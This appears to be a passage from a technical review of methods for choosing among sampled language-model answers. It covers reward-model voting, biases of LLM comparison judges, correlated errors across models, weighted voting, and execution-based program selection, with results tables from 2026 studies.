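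Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method with three small models from 2024, two reward models and five benchmarks. With 128 samples per question, it beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives some results for Qwen2.5-3B with the GRM reward model. The column for summed scores uses the total raw score of all solutions with the same answer.

| Benchmark | Vote | Best-of-N | Summed scores | Majority of the Bests |
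|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.40% | 63.95% | 67.45% | 69.95% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 52.50% | 49.00% | 53.10% | 56.45% |
| GSM8K | 80.40% | 80.95% | 81.25% | 82.85% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.20% | 77.70% | 54.90% | 77.40% |

On MATH-500 and in chemistry, best-of-N did worse than the vote, but combining its scores with the vote worked better than the vote alone. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the combination was no better than best-of-N.

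Summing the scores failed badly on that benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 36.35% of the time, compared with 75.75% for the vote. Negative scores are a likely cause, because each additional solution with a negative score would lower its answer's total. Rules based on ranks avoid this problem because they use only the order of the solutions, but they ignore how large the differences between scores are, which can matter when the scores are good. With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, summing scores gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 69.45% on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, ahead of Majority of the Bests at 66.00%.

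## Errors the comparison agent makes

A comparison agent can pick a wrong solution because it misjudges the reasoning or because it is swayed by features unrelated to correctness. Researchers have measured four such preferences: for certain positions in the list, for longer or more polished text, for the agent's own style, and for the answer most candidates share. The last most directly limits the agent's ability to correct a wrong majority, because an agent that always follows the majority gives the same answer as the vote.

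### Position in the list

In the usual test for order effects, the agent compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first. An agent that favors whichever answer is shown first on half of the pairs, and whichever is shown second on the other half, has a high flip rate but no overall position bias.

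*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. On pairs of chatbot answers, position bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, so newer models are not always less biased. The median flip rate over 16 models was higher on harder material, at 17% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness, compared with 9% on the chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected these results.

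A model's position bias can even change direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders for 273 pairs and the first for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first for one, although Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for it on chatbot answers. Developers therefore have to measure position bias on their own task and prompt.

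*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as lists grew longer, models increasingly chose options near the start, even though the correct options were spread evenly. A comparison agent given many solutions in one prompt may have the same bias.

The simplest remedy for position bias is to compare the candidates in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of calls and still requires a way to break ties. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, so ties will be common where a verdict is most needed. The survey also describes training that rewards a model for verdicts that are correct and stay the same in both orders.

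### Length and polish

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is the longer one, minus its accuracy when the right answer is the shorter one. A positive value means the judge favors longer answers. The table applies this measure to results from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tested reward models on short and verbose solutions to GSM8K problems. The last column gives the bias after a correction for length.

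| Reward model | Accuracy, right solution concise | Accuracy, right solution verbose | Length bias | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

Only DeBERTa favored verbose solutions. The other three models did better when the right solution was concise. The correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose right solutions to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds, so it seems to have relied mostly on length.

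Models that compare two answers also differ in how length affects their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, a Claude model leaned toward the shorter version, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 models, but they used ordinary pairs of answers and a single prompt. Deliberately padding an answer is probably a more sensitive test.

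A benchmark can hide a bias toward more informative answers if those answers are usually right. The vision-language judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When that share was raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

Cues that suggest quality can also mislead a comparison agent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) attached such cues to one of two candidate programs and had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, choose between them. On hard repair tasks, presenting the wrong program as refined lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, and supporting it with an appeal to authority lowered accuracy by 11.8. Swapping the order of the programs would not cancel this effect, because the cue moves with the program.

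General-purpose fixes have a mixed record. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of model and debiasing strategy on chatbot answers, and only two gave a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons (11.5 and 7.5 points).

### Its own model's style

*UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers far higher than other judges did, and some rated them lower. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of open-ended prompts.

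Raw figures like these can make a lack of ability look like favoritism, because a model that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model. If a judge picked its own wrong answers over right ones 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answers 55% of the time, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference.

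A bias toward one model's style matters more in pools that mix models. When all the candidates come from one model, they share its style, so the bias gives none of them much of an advantage. Removing the models' names may not be enough to prevent the bias, since *UDA* reports that large models favor their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing it through the style of the responses and the data used in post-training.

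### The answer most candidates share

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic experiment on human conformity. Each of 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first answered multiple-choice questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it got right, adding the answers of seven supposed participants who all chose the same wrong option. The models switched to that option 13.3% of the time. When the prompt told them to reason first, the rate fell to 6.7%.

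Models conformed more on harder tasks. Soffer and colleagues ranked the nine tasks by their difficulty for the other 11 models, and the rank correlation between difficulty and a model's conformity averaged 0.48. This adds to the problem that comparison agents can rank solutions worse than chance when correct answers are rare.

Having one correct participant among the seven did not change the conformity rate on average. But the four largest models conformed less with each correct participant added, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three. The smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority.

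The participants in this experiment gave only an answer letter, so the models had no reasoning to check, whereas a comparison agent does. But the experiment also left out every question that a model could not solve alone, and on those questions a model has less basis for rejecting the majority answer.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent that reads the reasoning does when the majority is wrong. The candidate solutions came from groups of small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, usually three per group, that had discussed the problem before answering. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer when the majority was right and when it was wrong. AMC is a set of problems from American school mathematics competitions.

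| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, the ordinary judge overturned 10.4% of correct majorities and recovered only 6.7% of outnumbered correct answers. It could beat majority vote only if correct answers were outnumbered at least one and a half times as often as they led. AgentAuditor, the researchers' own method, could beat majority vote even if correct answers were outnumbered only about 4% as often as they led.

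The ordinary judge did much better on AMC, but this result may come from very few problems. Its 72.7% equals 8/11 and AgentAuditor's 81.8% equals 9/11, so the two may differ by a single case. The GSM8K rates probably cover only problems on which the models disagreed, because the judge's overall accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the vote's in all four discussion systems that Yang and colleagues tested. It would have been far below the vote's if the judge had lost a tenth of all correct majorities.

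### Auditing the step where solutions diverge

AgentAuditor has the agent read the places where solutions part ways instead of the full solutions. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each solution into steps and represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers.
2. It merges steps that are similar enough. Solutions that begin the same way share a path, which forks where they diverge.
3. At each fork, the agent reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch. It checks the arithmetic, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any added assumptions, then picks a branch.
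4. It repeats this at the next fork until it reaches an answer. The system can also keep several branches open, so that one bad choice does not eliminate the correct solution.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four slices of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One wrong solution adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas. Another counts Kate, who is mentioned in the problem, as a seventh eater. Both solutions read smoothly, but each error is easy to see next to a solution that does the same step correctly.

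Yang and colleagues also trained the agent to ignore popularity. Each training example was a fork where one branch led to the correct answer and the other did not. Most solutions were right at some forks and wrong at others, so the agent could not reliably choose correctly by following the majority. The software also shuffled the branches.

Across four discussion systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor averaged 3.2 points higher accuracy than majority vote. The gain was smaller with better models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored above 92% with majority vote.

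Another test separates the effect of the forks from the effect of training. In it, all methods chose among the same three answers to each factual question from two benchmarks.

| Method | MuSiQue, accuracy | MuSiQue, recovery rate | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 29.8% | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| ordinary judge | 30.5% | 51.2% | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 43.2% | 60.9% | 36.6% |
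| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 47.7% |

Showing the agent the forks raised accuracy even without training, and training added about two more points. On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge had the highest recovery rate but the lowest accuracy. It overruled the vote on 45.7% of the questions where the answers differed, and its new answer was right 29.8% of the time. The trained agent overruled the vote on 25.6% of these questions, and its new answer was right 38.8% of the time. It was more accurate than the ordinary judge there because it overruled fewer correct majorities.

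The order of the branches affected some of the trained agent's decisions. Shuffling the branches changed 11.9% of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, though accuracy changed by less than one point.

### When to overturn a two-to-one vote

Minority Sentinel, the classifier by He and colleagues, deals with loss more directly by overruling the majority only when the evidence is strong. Its candidates came from debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The minority was right in 175 of the 686 two-to-one splits, or 25.5%. This share ranged from 14.0% on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA. Always siding with the minority would have lowered overall accuracy by 19.2 percentage points.

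The classifier turns each debate into 22 numbers. Ten describe how the models argued, such as how often they endorsed each side's reasoning, and four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the arguments without knowing the right answer. A set of decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the software overturns the vote if this probability exceeds a threshold. For each benchmark, He et al. chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while preserving at least 95% of the correct majorities. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, so the estimated probability usually had to be well above one half.

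| Who decides | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o recovered 40% of the correct minority answers, while the Minority Sentinel classifier recovered 22%. But GPT-4o also overturned 18% of the correct majorities, compared with 2% for the classifier.

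The gain of 1.7 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure it. The gain was 1.1 points when they used one threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen on those predictions. The method also needs debates with known answers for training.

### Repeating the comparison

Repeating a comparison many times and taking the most common verdict removes random error but, like a majority vote over samples, still selects the solution the agent tends to favor. That preference can depend on the order of the solutions as well as their content. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest position bias, was also among the most consistent when they repeated a comparison.

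The table shows three made-up agents that each choose between a right and a wrong solution. The right solution is equally likely to come first or second.

| Chance of a right verdict if the right solution is first / second | One call | Most common of 101 verdicts, same order every time | Most common of 101 verdicts, new random order each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 40% | 65% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 40% / 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
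| 70% / 20% | 45% | 50% | 16% |

The first agent can tell the solutions apart but is biased toward the first position. Repeating the comparison in a fixed order is less accurate than a single call, because the final choice is almost always wrong when the right solution is second. Shuffling the order fixes this. The second agent prefers the wrong solution in either order, so repetition makes the error nearly certain. The third agent prefers the wrong solution and is also biased toward the first position. Shuffling removes the position bias, which had led the agent to choose the right solution half the time, but leaves the preference for the wrong one.

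*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that runs its judge three times on visual puzzles without shuffling the candidates between runs, and lists this as a limitation. Extra calls may help even without shuffling, so a fair test of shuffling has to keep the number of calls equal. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this by comparing a vote over eight different orders with a vote over eight repeats in the original order.

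Ma and Zhang found little benefit from having a model check its own answers repeatedly. The model judged each of its five most common answers four times, and the software overruled the vote only if the model rejected the leading answer all four times and accepted one particular alternative all four times. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Sampling eight more solutions from the same model did not help much either. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer in only 4.5% of cases, and at least five repeated the wrong answer in 30.8%.

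### Hiding or showing the vote counts

Vote counts are useful evidence when the majority is usually right, but they also make it easy for the agent to choose an answer without reading the solutions. The experiment by Soffer and colleagues is the clearest evidence of harm, because the models had answered every question correctly before they saw the other answers. Conformity rose by 3.5 points when the wrong majority was labeled as the model's own group and fell by 5.6 when it was labeled as another group, even though the labels carried no information about the question. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting independent judgments before a model sees others' answers.

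Evidence from actual selection methods is weaker. Ji and colleagues hid the vote counts from one of the judges in their medical experiment, but the two methods they compared also differed in other ways. In AgentAuditor, Yang and colleagues show the agent how many solutions support each branch and rely on training to limit the effect of those counts. They did not test the same agent with the counts hidden.

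Leaving out the counts may not hide the majority, because an agent that reads eight solutions can see that five end in the same answer. Showing one solution per answer would prevent this, but the solution chosen for the correct answer might be a poor one. The counts can also be used after the comparison, as in Ji and colleagues' weighted vote.

### Selecting or rewriting

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared selecting a response with writing a new one on 42 tasks that included coding, ethics and summarization. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a response. Either a panel of three other models selected the best one, or Claude Sonnet combined the three responses into a new one. Judges then compared the result with a single response from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

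The selected responses had a win rate of 81.0% and the rewritten ones 17.9%. Much of this gap came from the judging, since the panel that selected the responses also rated them. With two independent judges, the win rates were 61.1% and 31.2%. Selection still won more often, but most of the tasks had no answer key, so the result reflects the judges' preferences more than correctness.

On problems with known answers, the outcome depends on how often the majority is right. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that received the full solutions and then solved the problem itself. On GSM8K, it recovered 34.7% of the outnumbered correct answers, five times as many as the ordinary judge. But it also lost 23.1% of the correct majorities, more than twice as many as the judge did. Training can help, as AggLM's results against majority vote showed.

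A strict rule for accepting new solutions can limit the losses. On GPQA Diamond, Ma and Zhang showed an 8-billion-parameter model its earlier candidates and had it write further solutions. They replaced the majority answer only when the new solutions all agreed on a different one. All 13 replacements corrected an error, but 353 pools of candidates qualified for correction, and the rule left nearly all of them unchanged.

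## Evidence from outside the samples: other models, documents and execution

When every sample from a model gives the same wrong answer, more samples will usually repeat it, and a comparison agent has no correct candidate to pick. To expose the error, a user needs information that does not come from the same model and prompt. Another model may have learned something different, a document may contradict the answer, or a computer may be able to reveal the error by running a program or checking a proof.

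### The effective number of voters

Samples from one model are independent given the problem, but different models can tend toward the same wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both effects with 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Two samples from one model varied almost independently around that model's average answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 in analyses that limited the influence of extreme quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same question.

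For answers that are either right or wrong, researchers write down a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer, and correlate the records of two models. Suppose each record has variance v and each pair of records has correlation r. The average of n records then has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent records has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

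m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula for samples on one problem has the same form, and here too the result never exceeds 1/r.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a group of model judges is equivalent to when picking the better of two responses. Its ten main judges were five small open models with two prompts each. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as fewer than five. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they count as only 1.4 judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

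Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes makes evidence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly took 100 pairs of responses, each with votes from ten judges. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of these trials, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

The effective number measures how much independent information a group provides, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate the group's vote will be. The three strong judges count as 1.4 voters, and their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak judges counts as 3.8 voters, but its majority was right on 91.5%.

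*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts by one model. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones. The researchers tried to make the errors less alike by assigning each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backward, but they report that this failed.

Models from one company should perhaps also count for less than one vote each. If five models from one family have an error correlation of 0.9, their five votes are worth only 1.1 independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) therefore proposes voting by family, and gives three conditions under which this beats an ordinary vote: errors are more alike within families than between them, each family is right more often than not, and some families have more models than others.

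Which company made a model is an imperfect guide to the errors it shares with other models, though. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairs of one strong and one weak model had a correlation of 0.07.

### Shared errors among better models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

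Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Even after accounting for company and architecture, they found that more accurate models shared more errors. This may be because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, but the study did not test this.

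When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in 2026. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, although with 15 models and four options, some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

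The researchers attribute the vote's defeat to correlated errors, but the models also differed greatly in strength. The weakest scored 57.7%, and the average was about 75%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the average.

Models can also agree because they interpret a task the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labeled the reasons for students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. They agreed with one another more than any of them did with human experts. Their majority label matched the experts no better than the best single model did (chance-corrected agreement of 0.57 versus 0.60).

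### When different models beat more samples

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results for voting across models. Qwen3-235B, an open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. The software then returned the solution from the 12 whose answer matched the most answers from the three models, breaking ties by how often each answer appeared among the 12. The table compares this panel with a majority vote over the 12 solutions and with Qwen3-235B scoring each solution separately.

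| Benchmark | Problems | Majority vote | Single-solution verifier | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

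The panel was the most accurate method on every benchmark, though its lead over the majority vote on GPQA could be due to chance. On AIME 2024, it found the correct answer in every pool that contained one.

Part of this gain may come from the panel's strength. On AIME 2024, the four models voting directly, with one solution each, solved 70% of the problems. Leaving out Qwen3-235B raised the score to 77%, while leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu therefore compared several samples from one model with single samples from several models, keeping average accuracy the same in both groups. Mixing models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 but had little or no benefit on AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

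Liu attributes the gains to differences in error correlation, which averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula above, four models from different families are equivalent to 1.7 independent voters, while even unlimited samples from one model would be equivalent to only 1.5.

### A law for votes across models

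Liu's law predicts how well a panel will do from four numbers: its size M, the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation r, and the chance s that a model that errs gives the popular wrong answer. Liu assumes that each problem has its own probability p that any given model solves it, and that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average a and a spread set by r. Any wrong answer other than the popular one is assumed to come from only one model.

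All M models then agree on the same wrong answer with probability

s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/r − 1.

The product is the chance that every model fails, and s^M is the chance that they all fail in the same way. The table applies the law to four models that are each right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation r | Chance s of the popular wrong answer | Vote is right | All four agree on a wrong answer |
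|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 77% | 8.1% |

If the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, all four fail on 12% of problems, compared with 0.8% if the errors are independent. Most of these failures look like a confident consensus if the models tend to give the same wrong answer, whereas the user can at least see disagreement if their wrong answers differ.

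The law counts every tie as a win for the correct answer, so its predictions are somewhat too high. After Liu extended it to allow several popular wrong answers, its predicted accuracy was off by an average of 2.8 points across seven benchmarks. It overestimated accuracy most on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the actual accuracy was 43%. Measuring a, r and s requires problems with known answers, although voting does not.

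A unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. On six GPQA questions, all four models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. Liu found that two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format, so faulty grading may have lowered other GPQA scores too. On another of the six questions, every model gave an energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram.

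### The vote or the best model

Liu's results conflict less with the Colombian test than they seem to, because Liu compares the panel with more samples from one model, while the Colombian study compares a vote with the best of 15 models. Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in strength.

This can happen even if their errors are independent. Take three models that choose between two options, one right 90% of the time and two right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the strong model and at least one weak one are right, or if both weak ones are right and the strong one is wrong:

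0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.79.

The vote is better than either weak model but 11 points worse than the strong one. It is therefore most useful when the models are about equally good and fail on different problems, or when the user does not know which is best. A user with enough problems with checked answers may do better by choosing the best model for that kind of problem.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this choice on a larger scale, with up to 67 models. The best of 15 models scored 92.3% on several fairly easy benchmarks. At least one of the 15 was right on 96.7% of the questions, and this oracle accuracy is again the ceiling for any method that picks one of the models' answers. Chen tried four programs that use the question to pick which model answers it, and none achieved a meaningful part of the possible 4.4-point gain.

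Pairwise error correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models each miss half the questions, and the error correlation between every pair is zero. If all the errors are independent, the three models fail together on 12.5% of the questions. But they could also all fail on one quarter of the questions, with a different model failing alone on each of the other three quarters. The pairwise correlations would still be zero, but all three models would fail together on 25% of the questions. On MATH-500, all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of the problems, while the estimate from pairwise correlations was about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio between the observed and estimated rates is uncertain.

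### Estimating skill from agreement between models

A weighted vote can avoid some of the damage from weak models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options is

w = log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)),

provided that the models' answers are independent given the correct one. A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the strong model always decides.

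The accuracies are unknown without an answer key, but the software can measure how often each pair of models agrees over many questions. Ai and colleagues call this second-order information and use it in a method named Inverse Surprising Popularity. For every answer s, it computes

advantage(s) = votes for s − Σ_i S(s, i).

S(s, i) is the probability that model i would answer s if one of the other models had answered differently, averaged over those other models. The method selects the answer with the largest advantage.

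Their example has four models and two options, A and B. Models 1 and 2 are always right, and models 3 and 4 guess. On one question, the first two answer A and the guessers answer B, so a vote ties. The calculation for model 1 goes through the other three models in turn:

- Model 2 answered A. If it had answered B, model 1 would never have answered A, because the two always agree. The probability is 0.
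- Models 3 and 4 answered B. If either had answered A, model 1 would still have had a 1/2 chance of answering A, because guesses carry no information.

The average is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for model 2 and 1/2 for each guesser, so the four values sum to 5/3 for A. For B they sum to 7/3. Each answer has two votes. Subtracting the sums from the votes gives A an advantage of 1/3 and B an advantage of −1/3, so the method correctly picks A. It is right on every question in this example, while a vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time.

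The method works because it treats agreement between models as a sign of skill, but this includes agreement that comes from a shared misconception. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to models with dependent answers, but frequent shared errors would still distort the results because the method has no correct answers to check against.

The gains on real questions are small. With four models from 2024 on MMLU, a broad academic test, the method scored 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for a vote and 91.0% for the best single model. Using second-order information to estimate the optimal weights scored 90.4%. At least two models disagreed on 31% of the questions, and any of these methods could change the result only on those questions.

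### Searching for evidence against a consensus

Some questions require information that none of the models has. All 15 models in the Colombian test missed a question about Resolution 368 of 2014, whose text was not in the prompt. Only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling that the researchers believe was too recent for the models' training data. Giving the models these documents would probably help more than adding voters.

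A system can also look for documents when the samples already agree. As mentioned earlier, 13% to 22% of unanimous answers in *Unanimously Wrong* were wrong on three medical benchmarks. The researchers tested such answers with a counter-evidence probe:

1. Qwen3-8B answers a question eight times, and all eight samples agree.
2. The model writes search queries intended to find support for other answers or evidence against its own.
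3. A search program retrieves matching documents from a medical collection.
4. The model answers eight more times with these documents in the prompt, along with an instruction to play devil's advocate.

The researchers count the consensus as overturned if the new majority no longer gives the original answer. This happened to 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensuses, depending on the benchmark, and to 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

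The documents, rather than the instruction to doubt, caused the difference. On MedQA, one of the three benchmarks, the devil's-advocate instruction alone overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong ones. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction still overturned 12.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.6% of the correct ones.

An overturned consensus is a warning, not proof that the original answer was wrong. On MedQA, 646 of the 746 unanimous answers were correct. At the rates above, the probe would overturn 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 correct ones. If the probe overturns an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong would rise from 13% to between 28% and 55%. If the answer survives, that chance would fall only to about 11% or 12%, because most wrong answers also survive.

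The probe is therefore better suited to deciding when to ask a human than to replacing the answer. The researchers combined it with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, and set a threshold using questions with known answers. On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and left the rest for a human.

The results also depend on how readily a model changes its answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong consensus answers but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones. All three models in the study had about 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were multiple-choice. Misleading documents might affect a larger model less, or it might make fewer errors that a search can expose.

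### Finding an input on which two programs differ

When the candidates are programs, running them can provide evidence. Two programs may look equally plausible to a model that reads their code, but if they return different outputs for the same input and only one output can be correct, at most one of the programs is right.

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) uses this to choose among programs. Its example has four candidate programs for returning the length of a piece of text.

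1. The software runs all four on the input "Banana". Two return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4, which makes three groups.
2. A language model compares the outputs in pairs and says which is right for "Banana". The output 6 wins the most comparisons, so the software keeps that group.
3. The model then looks for differences inside the group. One program counts the letters and the other always returns 6, so the model proposes the input "Apple".
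4. The software runs both programs on "Apple" to confirm that they differ. One returns 5 and the other 6.
5. The model says that 5 is right, and the software returns the program that counts letters.

The model only has to judge a few concrete outputs instead of deciding which long program is better. If it proposes an input on which the programs do not differ, the software detects this.

The researchers tested the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with 25 candidates per task from each of five older models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, judged which output was right. When the software kept the largest group instead, accuracy fell by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Without the search for new inputs, it fell by 7.7 points. The full method needed about 26 model calls per task, compared with a maximum of 600.

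The gains were also large when one model performed every step. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's first program was right 55.7% of the time, and the program selected from ten was right 88.4% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 71.4% and 92.9%. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen excluded tasks on which the candidates were all right or all wrong, so a perfect selector would score 100%. The scores therefore measure selection well but overstate how many tasks the system would solve in practice.

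The guarantees for an imperfect judge assume its verdicts are independent, on the grounds that separate calls share no memory. But a model that misreads the task may misjudge the same kind of output in every call. The method also cannot detect a bug that all the candidates share, because the bug causes no difference between their outputs.

### Tests with known outputs

A test can expose a bug that several programs share if someone knows the right output independently. In another experiment by Liu, four models each wrote a program for every task in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. On 147 of the 164 tasks, all four programs behaved identically on a set of inputs. On about seven of those 147 tasks, the program still failed hidden tests.

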